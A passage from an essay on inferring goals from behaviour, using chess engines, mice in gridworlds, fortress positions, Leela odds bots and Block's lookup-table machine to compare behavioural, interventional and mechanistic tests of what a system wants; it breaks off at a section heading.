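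Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we have to assume something about the goal or the planner that behaviour can't establish, and that people do this whenever they judge each other. MEG relies on such an assumption. It allows only planners that choose better moves more often, to a degree set by β, and planners that do the reverse. This excludes a planner that ignores the goal and follows π. A drawback is that MEG treats all errors as noise, whereas the three-ply program makes the same blunder every time. Taking the queen loses by force, so against a strong opponent it scores as badly as any move can, and every positive β gives it less than an equal share of the probability. A tester who saw many such traps and searched for the best-fitting goal might conclude that the program wants queens.

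A program's code may help distinguish between goals that fit the same moves. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want to win his money and think from the cards that she is ahead. Or she may want to flatter him by losing and think from his confident manner that he is ahead. In one version of her code, she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls if they are above half. In the other, she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls if they are below half. The code distinguishes the two goals only if the variable called "probability of winning" actually represents her probability of winning.

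### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such repair will make goal-directedness an objective measurement. Some of their examples, like the grid without cheese, involve goals that the system can't affect. In another, a stone replaces the mouse, and since it can't move, its behaviour is as good as it could be. In a third, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns, so random movement looks the same as pursuing the black hole.

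MEG gives an uninformative zero in all three cases, because the stone has only one option and nothing the mouse does changes the utility.

Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may handle the stone example but are less sure about the black hole, because the result depends on how we describe the outcomes. If we record only that the mouse fell in, the score is zero. If we count falling in from the left and from the right as different outcomes, a mouse that always turns right scores 0.69 nats, the maximum for one decision, for the goal of falling in from that side. This is the trivial goal again, because the side only restates the mouse's action. A tester can avoid this by fixing the list of outcomes beforehand, but MEG has no rule for choosing the list.

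Goals that the system can affect are harder to deal with. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether the mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese, whether cream cheese would do, and whether the mouse would be satisfied with legal ownership. If we write a goal as a list of conditions, we can always add another that happened to hold in every test. If a tennis player has met only weak opponents and won every match by a wide margin, "wants to win by a wide margin" fits as well as "wants to win". It may even get a higher MEG score, as the narrower goal does in CliffWorld.

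No finite test could rule out every such addition, but a test can distinguish between two stated goals that predict different actions. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to using the measures as practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the measures only in suitable settings.

They also argue that a goal can lie partly outside the system. For example, a mouse may learn to find cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow.

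### Winning, scoring highly and not losing

A chess program's search compares evaluation scores, and a high score usually goes with winning but isn't the same thing. So "it wants the highest evaluation score" is a rival explanation to "it wants to win". Another is "it wants not to lose", which counts a draw as being as good as a win. All three predict the forced recapture on d4, so that move doesn't help us choose between them.

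The goal about scores needs a formula that an outsider can calculate. If the goal is only to play whatever move the program's own search rates highest, almost every chess program fits it, and it amounts to the goal in the table that gives 1 point for each move that π selects. Suppose instead that the score is the material count after the program's next move, using Shannon's values, with 0 for a draw by repetition.

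Wanting material and wanting to win predict different moves in a simple endgame. White has a king on f6 and a pawn on f7, Black has only a king on h7, and it is White's turn. Promoting the pawn to a queen gives a material score of +9, but it leaves Black with no legal move and not in check, so the game is a draw by stalemate. Promoting to a rook gives only +5, but Black must reply Kh6, and Rh8 is checkmate. A program that counts material and doesn't check for stalemate will make a queen. A program that wants to win will make a rook or choose one of the king moves that win more slowly. White can't lose, because a lone king can't give checkmate, so "it wants not to lose" fits all nine legal moves equally well.

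In the other rows of the table, White can either repeat the position for a guaranteed draw or play on. The percentages are White's chances of winning and losing against a particular opponent.

| White's choice | To win, with a draw worth ½ | Highest material score | Not to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote to a queen or a rook | Rook | Queen | No preference |
| Repeat, or play on a pawn down (60% win, 40% loss) | Play on | Repeat | Repeat |
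| Repeat, or play on a pawn up (40% win, 60% loss) | Repeat | Play on | Repeat |
| Repeat, or play on a pawn up (60% win, 40% loss) | Play on | Play on | Repeat |

Suppose a program values a win at 1, a loss at 0 and a draw at v. If playing on always leads to a win or a loss, the program should play on when its chance of winning is greater than v. A tester can use this to estimate v, the only unknown value when we score only results. A program that repeats the position to draw when its chance of winning is 55 percent, but plays on when it is 65 percent, behaves as if a draw were worth about 0.6.

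The estimate assumes that the program judges its chances correctly. A program that repeats the position when it has a 60 percent chance of winning may care only about not losing, or it may want to win and wrongly put its chance at 40 percent. This is a small case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and more positions of the same kind won't solve it.

### Ella's two interpreters

Dennett thinks that sometimes there is nothing further to find out. He brings back Jones and Brown, the bettors from the bar code, and has them interpret a woman called Ella. They broadly agree about her beliefs and desires but differ on some details, so they sometimes make different predictions. Suppose each makes 1,000 predictions. Both are right 850 times and both are wrong 50 times. In the remaining 100 cases, each is right 50 times, with no pattern that either could use to improve. Each is right 90 percent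 of the time overall.

In one momentous disagreement, Brown predicts that Ella will decide to kill herself, and Jones predicts that she won't. Dennett denies that her suicide would show that Brown understood her better. Jones expected to be wrong about one time in ten and would count this as one of those times. Brown did the same after wrongly predicting whether Ella would order the steak or the lobster, and Jones's excuse is no worse than Brown's.

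Dennett thinks some interpretations can be refuted. It would be hopeless, for example, to insist that Ella mistook the bullets for chocolates wrapped in foil and so didn't believe the gun was loaded. He also grants that a close look at Ella in the last moments would favour Brown's interpretation. But those details belong to the design or physical stance, and both interpreters had agreed to treat them as noise so that they could make quick predictions.

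If failing to foresee a suicide is far worse than a false alarm, anyone responsible for Ella should still act on Brown's prediction. Dennett can accept this, since he lets observers choose a pattern according to their practical needs.

The philosopher Donald Davidson also allows more than one correct interpretation, but compares them to the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which describe the same temperature in different numbers. Dennett thinks the comparison fails because the two scales never lead to different forecasts, while Brown and Jones sometimes bet against each other.

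Realists such as Fodor disagree. As Dennett describes Fodor's view, beliefs are structures in the brain, and behaviour reflects them with some noise. The bar code frames fit this picture because the program that printed them starts with a perfect pattern and then adds noise. On this view, Ella's brain either contained the intention or didn't, so one interpreter was wrong, however good his record.

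Dennett replies that a clear pattern needn't come from a clear original. He makes another set of frames by scattering black dots most thickly around five centres, with no edges. He then repeatedly places a small window at random on the frame and turns all the dots inside it the colour of the majority. Bars with fairly sharp edges gradually appear, though no step draws a bar. If Ella's behaviour arises like this, her brain may contain nothing that matches either Brown's list of beliefs or Jones's.

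Fodor's answer works better for many chess programs than for Ella, because we can read their code. If a program compares results using a stored value of ½ for a draw, "it wants not to lose" is wrong about that program, even if this explanation predicts the moves as often as "it wants to win" does. If the code contains no such value, the two interpreters are in the same position as Jones and Brown.

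## Testing the description when conditions change

When a program's code doesn't settle what it is aiming at, a tester can change the conditions and see what it does. Past games are a poor guide because their conditions hardly vary. In most of them the side that wins material goes on to win the game, so "it wants to win" and "it wants material" predict nearly the same moves. Many programs also start from an opening book, a stored list of good moves for familiar positions, and these may be the same moves a long search would have chosen. If the tester removes one of White's knights before the game, the position is no longer in the book. A program that can search will still find a reasonable move, but one that has only the book can't continue.

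*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into a general test. It counts a system as an agent if the system would change its policy when its actions had different effects. The paper describes a rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe. A measure that considers only what the rock does might credit it with the goal of stopping the water, but the rock would be no different if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, by contrast, would change its price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price.

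They see a second advantage over methods that look for a short description, such as the agent-or-device test. If a system chooses only once between two options, one bit is enough to record everything it did, and no goal can describe that choice more briefly. The system might still choose differently if the consequences changed.

### The mouse on the ice

The main example is a mouse on the middle of three squares, which can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the side it chose only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slides to the other side. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If the mouse goes right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.70. The table gives this probability under other conditions.

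| Conditions | Chance of cheese if it goes right | Chance if it goes left | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| Cheese is on the right only 10% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice carries the mouse to the wrong side 75% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| Ice always carries the mouse to the right | 0.90 | 0.90 | Neither |

A mouse that turns right out of habit does as well as a cheese-seeking mouse in the first row, but its behavior in the next two reveals the habit.

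The last row helps check whether the mouse adapts in order to reach the cheese. When the ice always carries it to the right, its choice has no effect, so it has no reason to choose differently if the cheese moves. If the mouse still turned towards the cheese, a reflex set off by the smell would be a better explanation.

A similar test separates ends from means. Suppose the experimenters give the mouse cheese regardless of where it ends up. If the mouse then stops adjusting to the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese.

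The mouse has to know about each change, so Kenton and colleagues look at its choices only after it has played many rounds and finished learning. They also assume it picks the best option. Real systems often don't, so a system that fails the test may have a different goal, but it may also lack information or skill.

### Changing the opponent, the position and the rules

Telling a chess engine about a change is harder. A typical engine receives the current position on every turn, but its code fixes the rules and the assumptions about the opponent's play, and it doesn't learn from one game to the next.

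If the opponent makes a reply that the engine had dismissed, the engine searches again from the new position and may drop its earlier plan, without help from its programmers. But it doesn't adapt if the opponent's habits change. In the nine-score tree from the first section, White avoids move C because Black's best reply leaves White at −6. Suppose that four times out of five, Black overlooks that reply and plays the one that gives White +9. Move C is then worth 0.2 × (−6) + 0.8 × 9 = +6 on average, more than White can get from A after any reply. A minimax program will still play A, even in its thousandth game against this opponent, unless a programmer replaces the minimum with an average.

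Changing the position can reverse the effect of a move. With a white king on f6, a white pawn on f7 and a black king on h7, promoting to a queen gives stalemate, while promoting to a rook mates two moves later at the latest. If Black also has a pawn on a7, Black can move it, so the new queen no longer gives stalemate and mates on g7 on the next turn. A program that looks three plies ahead, recognises stalemate and prefers the fastest mate will switch from a rook to a queen by itself. A table of stored moves would switch only if somebody had entered both positions.

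Suppose the rules change so that stalemate counts as a win for the player who causes it. White has a king on d6 and a pawn on e7, Black's king is on e8, and it is White's turn. Under the usual rules, all six legal moves draw. Under the new rule, Ke6 wins at once because it leaves Black without a legal move. An ordinary engine will still treat all six moves as equal until a programmer changes the score for stalemate. The search then finds Ke6 and also starts to steer towards such positions from several moves away. The programmer changes one number, whereas someone with a table of stored moves would have to revise every entry the new rule affects.

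A new winning condition can take more work. In the variant King of the Hill, a player also wins by moving their king to one of the four centre squares. If we add that condition to the three-ply program, it will find the win when its king is two moves from the centre. It won't find a win from three moves away, which takes five plies, and it will miss the threat from an opposing king two moves away, which arrives on the fourth ply. The program judges the positions at the end of its search by counting material, which doesn't include how close a king is to the centre. Its programmers would have to write a new evaluation function, or train a new network if the engine uses one.

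Kenton and colleagues would say that in such cases the agent is the engine together with the process that created it. They give the example of a thermostat connected to a heater that somebody has altered to cool the room. The thermostat doesn't adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the alteration. Similarly, they count the training process as an agent, but generally not the trained policy once training has stopped.

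### Blocked positions and the fifty-move rule

Some chess positions can help test whether an engine wants material for its own sake or as a means to winning, without any change to the code. Extra material usually helps a player win. In a fortress, the side with less material has set up a defence that the other side can't break through, so the extra material no longer affects the result. An engine that wanted material only as a means to winning, and recognised the fortress, would stop valuing the extra material there.

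Many engines don't recognise fortresses. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives a position in which White has extra pieces that can't achieve anything, while Black can safely shuffle the king back and forth. Stockfish rates White as clearly winning until its search reaches the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. A search of 20 plies (ten moves by each side) reaches that draw only when 40 of the fifty moves have been played.

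The same thing happens in tournament games. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a game in which Stockfish evaluated its advantage at +7 after searching 11 billion positions. Its evaluation stayed above +3, which normally means a better than 99 percent chance of winning, for over 100 moves, but the game ended in a draw. The opponent was Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that uses a much larger neural network and searches far fewer positions. A related network by Monroe and Chalmers judged the position correctly without any search. It gave a draw a probability of 76 percent and put 93 percent on the only move that held the draw. But the post on Stockfish reports that Leela does no better than Stockfish on positions like the one it shows, so the larger network doesn't solve the problem in general.

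Engines' behavior as a draw under the fifty-move rule approaches gives us more evidence about their goals. The chess writer Dana Mackenzie reached a completely blocked position against the program Fritz 7, which had more material. After 49 aimless moves by each side, Fritz pushed a pawn on move 94, which restarted the count. It pushed another on move 142, then ran out of ways to avoid the draw, and the game ended on move 192. When Mackenzie gave Fritz 9 a position from the game, it rated White 2.6 pawns ahead and still did after fifteen minutes.

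In a 2007 match between the programs Rybka and Zappa, Zappa's operator used this habit to predict Rybka's play. Rybka had more material but couldn't break Zappa's fortress, and around move 100 its operator offered a draw. Zappa's operator refused, although Zappa had no winning chances. Doggers, who was standing beside the board, asked why and, according to *What a way to win*, was told that Rybka would soon give up a pawn to avoid the fifty-move draw, because it rated its position above 0.00, the score for a draw. Zappa won the game. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka in a similar way in 2008. According to Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess*, he blocked the position and let Rybka win material. Rybka then opened the position to avoid the draw and was checkmated on move 271.

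Two descriptions explain why Rybka gave up a pawn rather than accept a draw. One is "it wants the highest evaluation score at the end of its search, and a draw scores 0", since being two pawns ahead instead of three is still better than zero. The other is "it wants to win and wrongly believes that extra material gives it winning chances here". Both lead to the same forecasts in blocked positions, and Zappa's operator could have used either. "It wants material" doesn't explain why Rybka gave up the pawn. "It wants to win" isn't enough on its own, because a predictor who recognised the fortress would expect Rybka to accept the draw.

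Another useful change is to give the engine more time, which can distinguish errors caused by too little search from more lasting ones. Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021), in *Chess AI*, tested Stockfish 14 on Plaskett's Puzzle, a composed position in which White has a deeply hidden win. After 77 seconds, at depth 30, Stockfish rated Black 2.84 pawns ahead, and the winning move wasn't among its top five. After 18 minutes, at depth 39, it ranked the winning move first and rated White 3.99 pawns ahead. The description had the right goal, and only its competence entry needed changing. Extra time made no such difference to Fritz 9 in the blocked position.

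Retraining can help when search doesn't. In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) tested a small version of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught chess program, on 53 positions that chess programs handle poorly, including fortresses. It solved 3.64 percent. After it trained by playing against itself from those positions, without being shown the answers, it solved 96.23 percent. It solved 88.24 percent when trained on a random part of the set and tested on the rest, but only 11.76 percent when trained on one well-known type of position and tested on another. The training process adapted to the new conditions, as Kenton and colleagues would expect, but what the program learned carried over mainly to similar positions.

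Stockfish's developers could probably improve how it handles fortresses too. A commenter on the Stockfish post says that every change to the program has to pass a series of test games against itself. Fortresses are rare in those games, so in the past, code for detecting them hasn't added enough strength to justify the complexity, though the commenter mentions some recent progress.

### Playing without a queen

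An engine's assumptions about its opponent matter most in odds games, where one side starts without some of its pieces. A player who starts without a queen will lose against perfect play whatever they do. If an engine in that position could search to the end of the game, minimax would score every move as a loss and give no basis for choosing among them. A real engine stops searching earlier and picks the line that leaves it least far behind, so it may pass up a move that sets a trap most people would fall into.

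The Leela Chess Zero project has built versions of its engine for odds games. According to a comment on Gillen's *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* (2025), they trained against Maia, a family of networks that imitate human players. The latest Maia network, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), predicts the move a person actually played 57.1 percent of the time. The odds bots don't consult Maia during a game, but their training has favoured moves that cause people trouble. A post in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) describes them as playing the "trickiest" move instead of the strongest and avoiding piece trades where they can.

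According to the same comment on Gillen's post, the odds network used to play worse when it searched beyond about 1,000 steps. The search would reject a good trap because it found the reply that spoiled it, even though a human opponent would often have missed that reply. If the engine wanted the best result against perfect replies, more search should have helped. The worse play is evidence that training had given the network moves suited to scoring points against people instead. The developers have since added a setting called contempt, which makes the search allow for a weaker opponent.

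An amateur rated about 2100 on Lichess in fast games beat Stockfish 16 on the first attempt when the program started without a rook. Against LeelaQueenOdds, which starts without a queen, the same player needed more than 50 games to win once with one minute per player, though the games were competitive with three minutes each. This is one person's experience. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports a total of 1,002,197 games played by the odds bots by early December 2025, including 697,911 by LeelaQueenOdds. It estimates that a person now needs to be close to international master strength to break even with LeelaQueenOdds in blitz.

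Gillen downloaded the results of LeelaPieceOdds, which offers 14 larger handicaps, from two knights to a queen and both rooks, and plotted them by handicap, time limit and the human player's rating. Gillen thinks the results make the bot look stronger than it is. People who start winning may move on to a smaller handicap, and players may hurry because the bot moves quickly. A few players can also distort the figures. One person played more than a thousand games and produced a spike in the results for players rated 1400 to 1499.

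The Jerusalem event avoided some of these problems by offering prize money and supervising the players. Leela started without a rook and moved at blitz speed, while each human had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move. The table also includes Leela's blitz results against leading grandmasters. A performance rating is the rating of a player who would be expected to get the same score against the same opponents.

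| Opponents at rook odds | Games | Leela won | Drawn | Leela lost | Performance rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jerusalem, all players | 31 | 18 | 8 | 5 | 2321 |
| Jerusalem, titled players only | 17 | 9 | 5 | 3 | 2417 |
| Blitz, grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 59 | 39 | 11 | 9 | 2909 |

Leela performed 96 points better against the stronger players in Jerusalem. With so few games, the gap could be luck, but the Leela Chess Zero project says the pattern is normal for its odds bots because they treat every opponent as strong enough to score 50 percent at the given odds. The bot therefore often allows an early draw by repetition if the opening goes badly, and weaker players accept it. If the bot would have scored 90 percent by playing on, it loses 0.4 points on average with each of these draws.

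The odds bots play as if they wanted to score points against a typical human of a fixed strength, so "It wants to score as many points as it can against this opponent" is wrong about them. Gillen suggests that a future version could study a player's past games and look for that person's likely mistakes, which would make that description more accurate.

Training against one kind of opponent can also make a program play worse against others. An explainer on Lichess, the site where the bots play, gives the example of rock-paper-scissors. A player who notices that an opponent always throws rock should switch to paper, but then loses if the opponent changes to scissors. The odds bots' tricks may similarly work badly against another engine, which would avoid them. A description that holds for games against people may therefore fail for games against engines.

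### Do chess bots have goals?

*Chess bots do not have goals* (2025) applies this reasoning to everything outside the game. The paper calls it odd to say that a chess bot is trying to win, because the bot doesn't protest when its opponent makes an illegal move, doesn't look for more games to win, and can't even tell that the boards it receives come from the same game. It accepts that "trying to win" explains the bot's choices among legal moves very well. But many utility functions fit those moves and differ about everything else, and training on chess doesn't select for one that favours winning in the wider world, since any part of the network that dealt with the wider world wouldn't help the bot choose chess moves.

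The post criticises *The Problem*, an introduction by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to the dangers of advanced AI. *The Problem* uses chess programs as an example of goal pursuit. A MIRI staff member who worked on it replied that chess systems do pursue goals, and are safe because they have so few possible actions that someone could list every output in advance and check that none is dangerous. The staff member recalled that the chess example was meant to answer the common objections that AI will never be better than people at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long time.

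The author answered with two definitions. Under the first, a system has a goal if its utility function has a simple description. A chess bot does not have one in this sense, because it ignores so many real-world actions that would help it win. Under the second, a system has a goal if it moves towards something more than away from it. The bot meets this definition, but the author thinks it is too weak to help us predict much about what a system will do in the long run.

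Part of this disagreement is about which actions the description covers. The fact that a bot doesn't bribe its opponent is weak evidence about its goal, because bribery isn't one of its options. We can find out more by giving it a new option. Suppose a programmer adds a "move" that removes the opponent's queen from the board, and writes the routine that computes the resulting position for the search. A minimax program will use this move as soon as it leads to a better result than the ordinary moves, without new training or a change to its goal. This supports the MIRI reply. If the programmer connects the same action to the machine but leaves it out of the move list, the program will never use it, which is consistent with the post's argument. "It wants to win" therefore applies to new actions only when the program's model of the game includes them and their effects.

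The author's list also includes the claim that a chess bot doesn't try to bait weaker opponents into mistakes, which is true of a standard engine but not of the Leela odds bots. For someone who only wants to predict moves, the second definition is more useful than the author allows. It becomes risky when people apply it to a system with many more options, such as a language model that can edit the file that stores a chess game.

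### Steering around obstacles

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use "want" in a purely behavioural sense in *Learning to Want*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that an AI wants something if it reliably steers towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change, whether or not it has any feelings about those outcomes.

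*The Road to Wanting*, from the same material, starts with a rock rolling down a hill. The rock gets lower, but a ravine halfway down would stop it. If an object kept changing course to avoid ravines and reached the bottom each time, Yudkowsky and Soares would say it behaved as if it wanted to be lower. A thermostat behaves a little like this, keeping a house between 70°F and 74°F through many kinds of weather. But if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater indefinitely, because it has no way to detect that the heating doesn't change the reading.

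Yudkowsky and Soares's next example is the golden digger wasp, which drags a cricket to its burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to fetch the cricket. The entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away while the wasp was inside. The wasp dragged it back to the entrance and went in to inspect again, and Fabre reported that he could repeat this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three repetitions. Yudkowsky and Soares think the second wasp behaved more as if it had an aim, because it found a new way to the same end when the old one failed. They add that it might only have been following a slightly less rigid set of rules.

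A chess engine does very well on this test during an ordinary game. If the opponent defends against one threat, it looks for another, even in positions nobody has seen before. In a blocked position, it is more like the thermostat with the stuck thermometer, as when Fritz 9 kept reporting an advantage of 2.6 pawns. From one game to the next, it is also like the first wasp. Copeland remembers watching strong players try out ways of blocking the position against engines online, while the engines repeated the same strategic errors.

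This test differs from that of Kenton and colleagues, who don't count a thermostat as an agent apart from its designers. A thermostat can overcome cold weather with its usual action, which is to turn on the heater. If someone turns the heater into a cooler, the same action has the opposite effect, and the thermostat can't adjust. A tester should try both kinds of change, because a system may cope with one and not the other.

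We also have to distinguish the program's goal from the goals of the people around it. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, wanted scientific fame and promotions, while Deep Blue searched for chess moves. In the match with Rybka, Zappa's operator turned down the draw, so "it wants to win" predicted that refusal only if "it" included the operator.

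### How to state the range

A goal description should therefore include the conditions under which it applies. The example below is for an imaginary test of a strong engine with the fortress problem described above.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| System | One version of the engine with fixed settings, not including its operator or developers |
| Actions | Legal chess moves |
| Conditions varied | Positions from real games and new ones set up by the tester; 1 to 60 seconds per move; several strong engines as opponents |
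| Conditions held fixed | The usual rules, the usual scores for a win, draw and loss, and a full set of pieces at the start |
| Known exception | Positions in which the pawns are locked together and neither side has made a capture or pawn move for 20 moves |
| Forecast for the exception | The engine keeps any extra material, then moves a pawn or gives one up shortly before the fifty-move draw |
| No forecast | Odds games, other rules, and anything that happens off the board |

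The number of tests limits how confident a tester can be. If a description fails in 1 percent of positions, it will still pass 300 independent tests in a row about 5 percent of the time. So 300 successes are good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, but only for positions chosen in the same way. If one position in a thousand is a fortress, a random sample of 300 will contain no fortresses about 74 percent of the time. A tester who cares about fortresses has to collect them on purpose and report those results separately.

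People can also protect a description by narrowing its range after every failure. "It wants to win, except in positions that it misjudges" can't be wrong, because nobody can tell which positions are exceptions until the engine has moved. Anyone can check beforehand whether the exception in the table applies, by looking at the pawns and counting the moves. That exception makes the description longer, but it also supports a new prediction, like the one Zappa's operator made when he turned down the draw.

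## Looking inside for a mechanism that matches the goal

Testers can only vary the conditions they think of, so a description that has passed every test may still fail in an unusual position. Looking inside the program provides another kind of evidence. If the program works out where its moves lead and chooses the ones that serve the goal, we have a reason to expect it to pursue that goal in positions nobody has tried. If it doesn't, the description may still predict well, but philosophers disagree about whether it is true or merely useful.

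### The program that wanted its queen out

In *Brainstorms*, Dennett (1981) recalls a chess program's designer criticising a rival program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. The rival program represented many things explicitly, but it contained nothing like the sentence "I should get my queen out early".

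Dennett doesn't explain where the habit came from, but Shannon's evaluation formula could produce it. Suppose a program playing White looks one ply ahead after 1. e4 e5. No move wins material, so the mobility term determines the choice. This term adds 0.1 points for each legal move White would have if it were White's turn and subtracts 0.1 for each legal move Black has. Qh5 scores highest of White's 29 options. The table compares it with three moves that are more common.

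| White's second move | Moves for White | Moves for Black | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qh5 | 39 | 26 | +1.3 |
| d4 | 38 | 30 | +0.8 |
| Bc4 | 33 | 29 | +0.4 |
| Nf3 | 27 | 29 | −0.2 |

The queen had four moves on its starting square and has 13 on h5. Black can defend the e-pawn with one knight and then attack the queen with the other, which starts the chase the designer described. Yet the formula contains nothing about when to move the queen.

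Dennett told this story in a review of Fodor's book *The Language of Thought*. Fodor thinks that believing something means having a sentence of an inner language stored in the head, where it can affect one's actions. We predict people's actions by reasoning from their beliefs and desires to the best thing for them to do. On Dennett's reading, Fodor expects states in the head to mirror the steps of that reasoning. Dennett thinks hamsters could make decisions as if they were good at calculating probabilities without having formulas of probability theory in their brains. Similarly, a tester can fit the rationality parameter β to a program's moves without expecting to find β in its code.

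For Dennett, it is enough that the behaviour has the right order. In *Real Patterns*, he takes this idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She thought it would generally be absurd to read Aristotle's account of practical reasoning as a record of mental processes. It interested her because it describes "an order which is there" whenever people act intentionally. Dennett adds that such order can arise without a stored rule, because selection preserves designs that work. Birds' wings conform to the principles of aerodynamics, though no bird stores them. Stockfish's developers keep changes that do well in test games, so a good pattern of play can survive in the program without anyone writing it as a rule.

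Dennett also argues that beliefs of this kind have effects. A "Free Lunch" sign will attract more people to a restaurant in New York than to one in Tokyo. We predict the difference from what passers-by will believe after reading the sign, and the colour of the lettering matters much less. He thinks that if changing a belief reliably changes behaviour, the belief is a cause of that behaviour.

Fodor answered in 1987 with the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that he requires a stored sentence only for beliefs that play a part in a process of thought. You probably believed that there are no elephants on Jupiter before anyone mentioned it, but you had no such sentence in your head. A system can also obey a rule that is implicit in the way it works. The chess program stores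 and consults board positions but never consults "get the queen out early", so Fodor has no reason to expect that rule among its stored sentences.

This reply protects Fodor's theory, but it means the designer's remark doesn't describe a belief in his theory's sense, even though it predicts the program's play. Fodor and Dennett could still agree about every line of the code. For someone using the description, whether the code explicitly represents the tendency matters most when the program changes. A programmer who wants to keep the queen at home can't delete a rule about queens, because there isn't one. They have to alter the mobility term, which may also change how the program develops its bishops. But if the program stores the value of a draw as a single number, the programmer can make it avoid draws more strongly by changing that number.

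### A machine with every answer stored

The philosopher Ned Block (1981) argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He thinks two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation even if only one was intelligent. His example is a machine that holds conversations by looking up its replies. The encyclopedia article *Blockhead (thought experiment)* explains that a conversation of any fixed length can open with only a finite number of sentences, each of which has a finite number of sensible replies, and so on. In principle, programmers could store a sensible reply for every case.

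In a chess version, we run the three-ply program in every legal position and write down its moves. A second machine looks up each position in this list and plays the listed move. It plays exactly as the program does, and falls into the same trap by taking the queen. Any test that only varies the position will give the two machines the same score. If "it wants to win and looks three plies ahead" is true of the program because of its behaviour, it seems to be true of the second machine too.

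Nobody could build the whole list, because chess has more than 10^40 legal positions, and writing down a billion moves per second would take over 10^23 years. A real program that plays well from any position must therefore choose its moves without a complete list. But this doesn't answer Block, whose argument is about what is possible in principle. Programmers have built smaller lists that store the results of positions with up to seven pieces, and an engine can use these tables to play such endings perfectly without searching. "It wants to win" predicts this engine's choices between winning and drawing moves as well as it would predict those of a program that searched to the end of the game.

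A defender of the behavioural view can point out that someone had to run the search to fill the list, so the goal did affect the moves, but earlier. If we treat the list as Kenton and colleagues treat the thermostat, the agent would be the list together with the process that produced it.

Block's two systems must respond alike to the same inputs, but they can also respond differently to the same repairs or damage. Erasing one entry from the list affects one position, while deleting one line of the search program may ruin its play in all of them. The goal description works equally well for predicting either machine's moves in the listed positions, and it is much shorter than the list. But it is misleading when used to predict what will happen after someone edits the machine.

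### Pieces with drives of their own

Kofman, Campitelli and Levin built a chess player in which no part plans for the whole side (*Chess as a Model of Collective Intelligence*, 2025). Each piece sees only the squares within a certain distance, remembers no earlier positions and can't plan ahead. In the most developed version, each piece scores its possible moves by features such as whether they put it in danger. The pieces also share the locations of the enemy king and the most valuable enemy piece they can see. The piece with the highest-scoring move then plays it.

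Their opponent was Stockfish 15.1, searching to depth 8. It always played its third-best move against pieces with hand-written rules, and chose at random between its second-best and third-best moves against pieces whose rules came from simulated evolution. Kofman and colleagues estimated the ratings of these two opponents at about 300 and 500, respectively.

| How the pieces chose | Games won |
|---|---|
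| Random legal moves | 0% |
| Hand-written rules | 20% |
| Hand-written rules with a drive to threaten enemy pieces and a view of seven squares | 42% |
| Rules from simulated evolution | 44% |

Kofman and colleagues give the pieces a maximum rating of 1050, like that of a casual player. This looks too high, because by the Elo formula a player rated 1050 should score about 96 percent against one rated 500.

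The pieces were good at forming defensive structures but bad at giving checkmate. Even with a large material lead, they often caused stalemate by taking away the enemy king's last free square without giving check. "It wants to win" wrongly predicts checkmate in those positions. Knowing the pieces' drives would have made the stalemates less surprising, since crowding a king can produce stalemate as easily as mate.

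The procedure selected rules by how many games they won, so winning did shape the evolved pieces from outside. Selection reduced the influence of hunger, a count of how long a piece had gone without a capture, almost to zero. This supports Dennett's claim that selection can produce order without a stored rule. But looking inside also helps, because the missing part corresponds to a particular kind of failure, the stalemates.

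### A strong player that doesn't search

A reader of Stockfish's source code can find the search and the comparison of scores that correspond to the goal. Some networks play well without such a search. In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, on Stockfish's evaluations. It has 270 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 18-layer network reached a rating of 2750 in standard chess but dropped closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back rank and keeps nearly all the other rules. Much of the network's skill therefore seems to depend on familiar arrangements of pieces.

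Lomasov and colleagues also trained probes, which are small classifiers that detect particular information in a network's internal activity. They tested for six human concepts, including control of the centre. Accuracy reached about 85 percent in early layers but was typically 50 to 65 percent by layer 15, where random guessing would give 50 percent. Probes trained on standard chess were 1 to 12 percentage points less accurate on 240 Chess960 positions, depending on the concept and type of probe.

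They conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts. The results are weaker evidence about whether it looks ahead, because a program could search six plies without representing anything a human player would call control of the centre.

### Looking for the third move inside Leela

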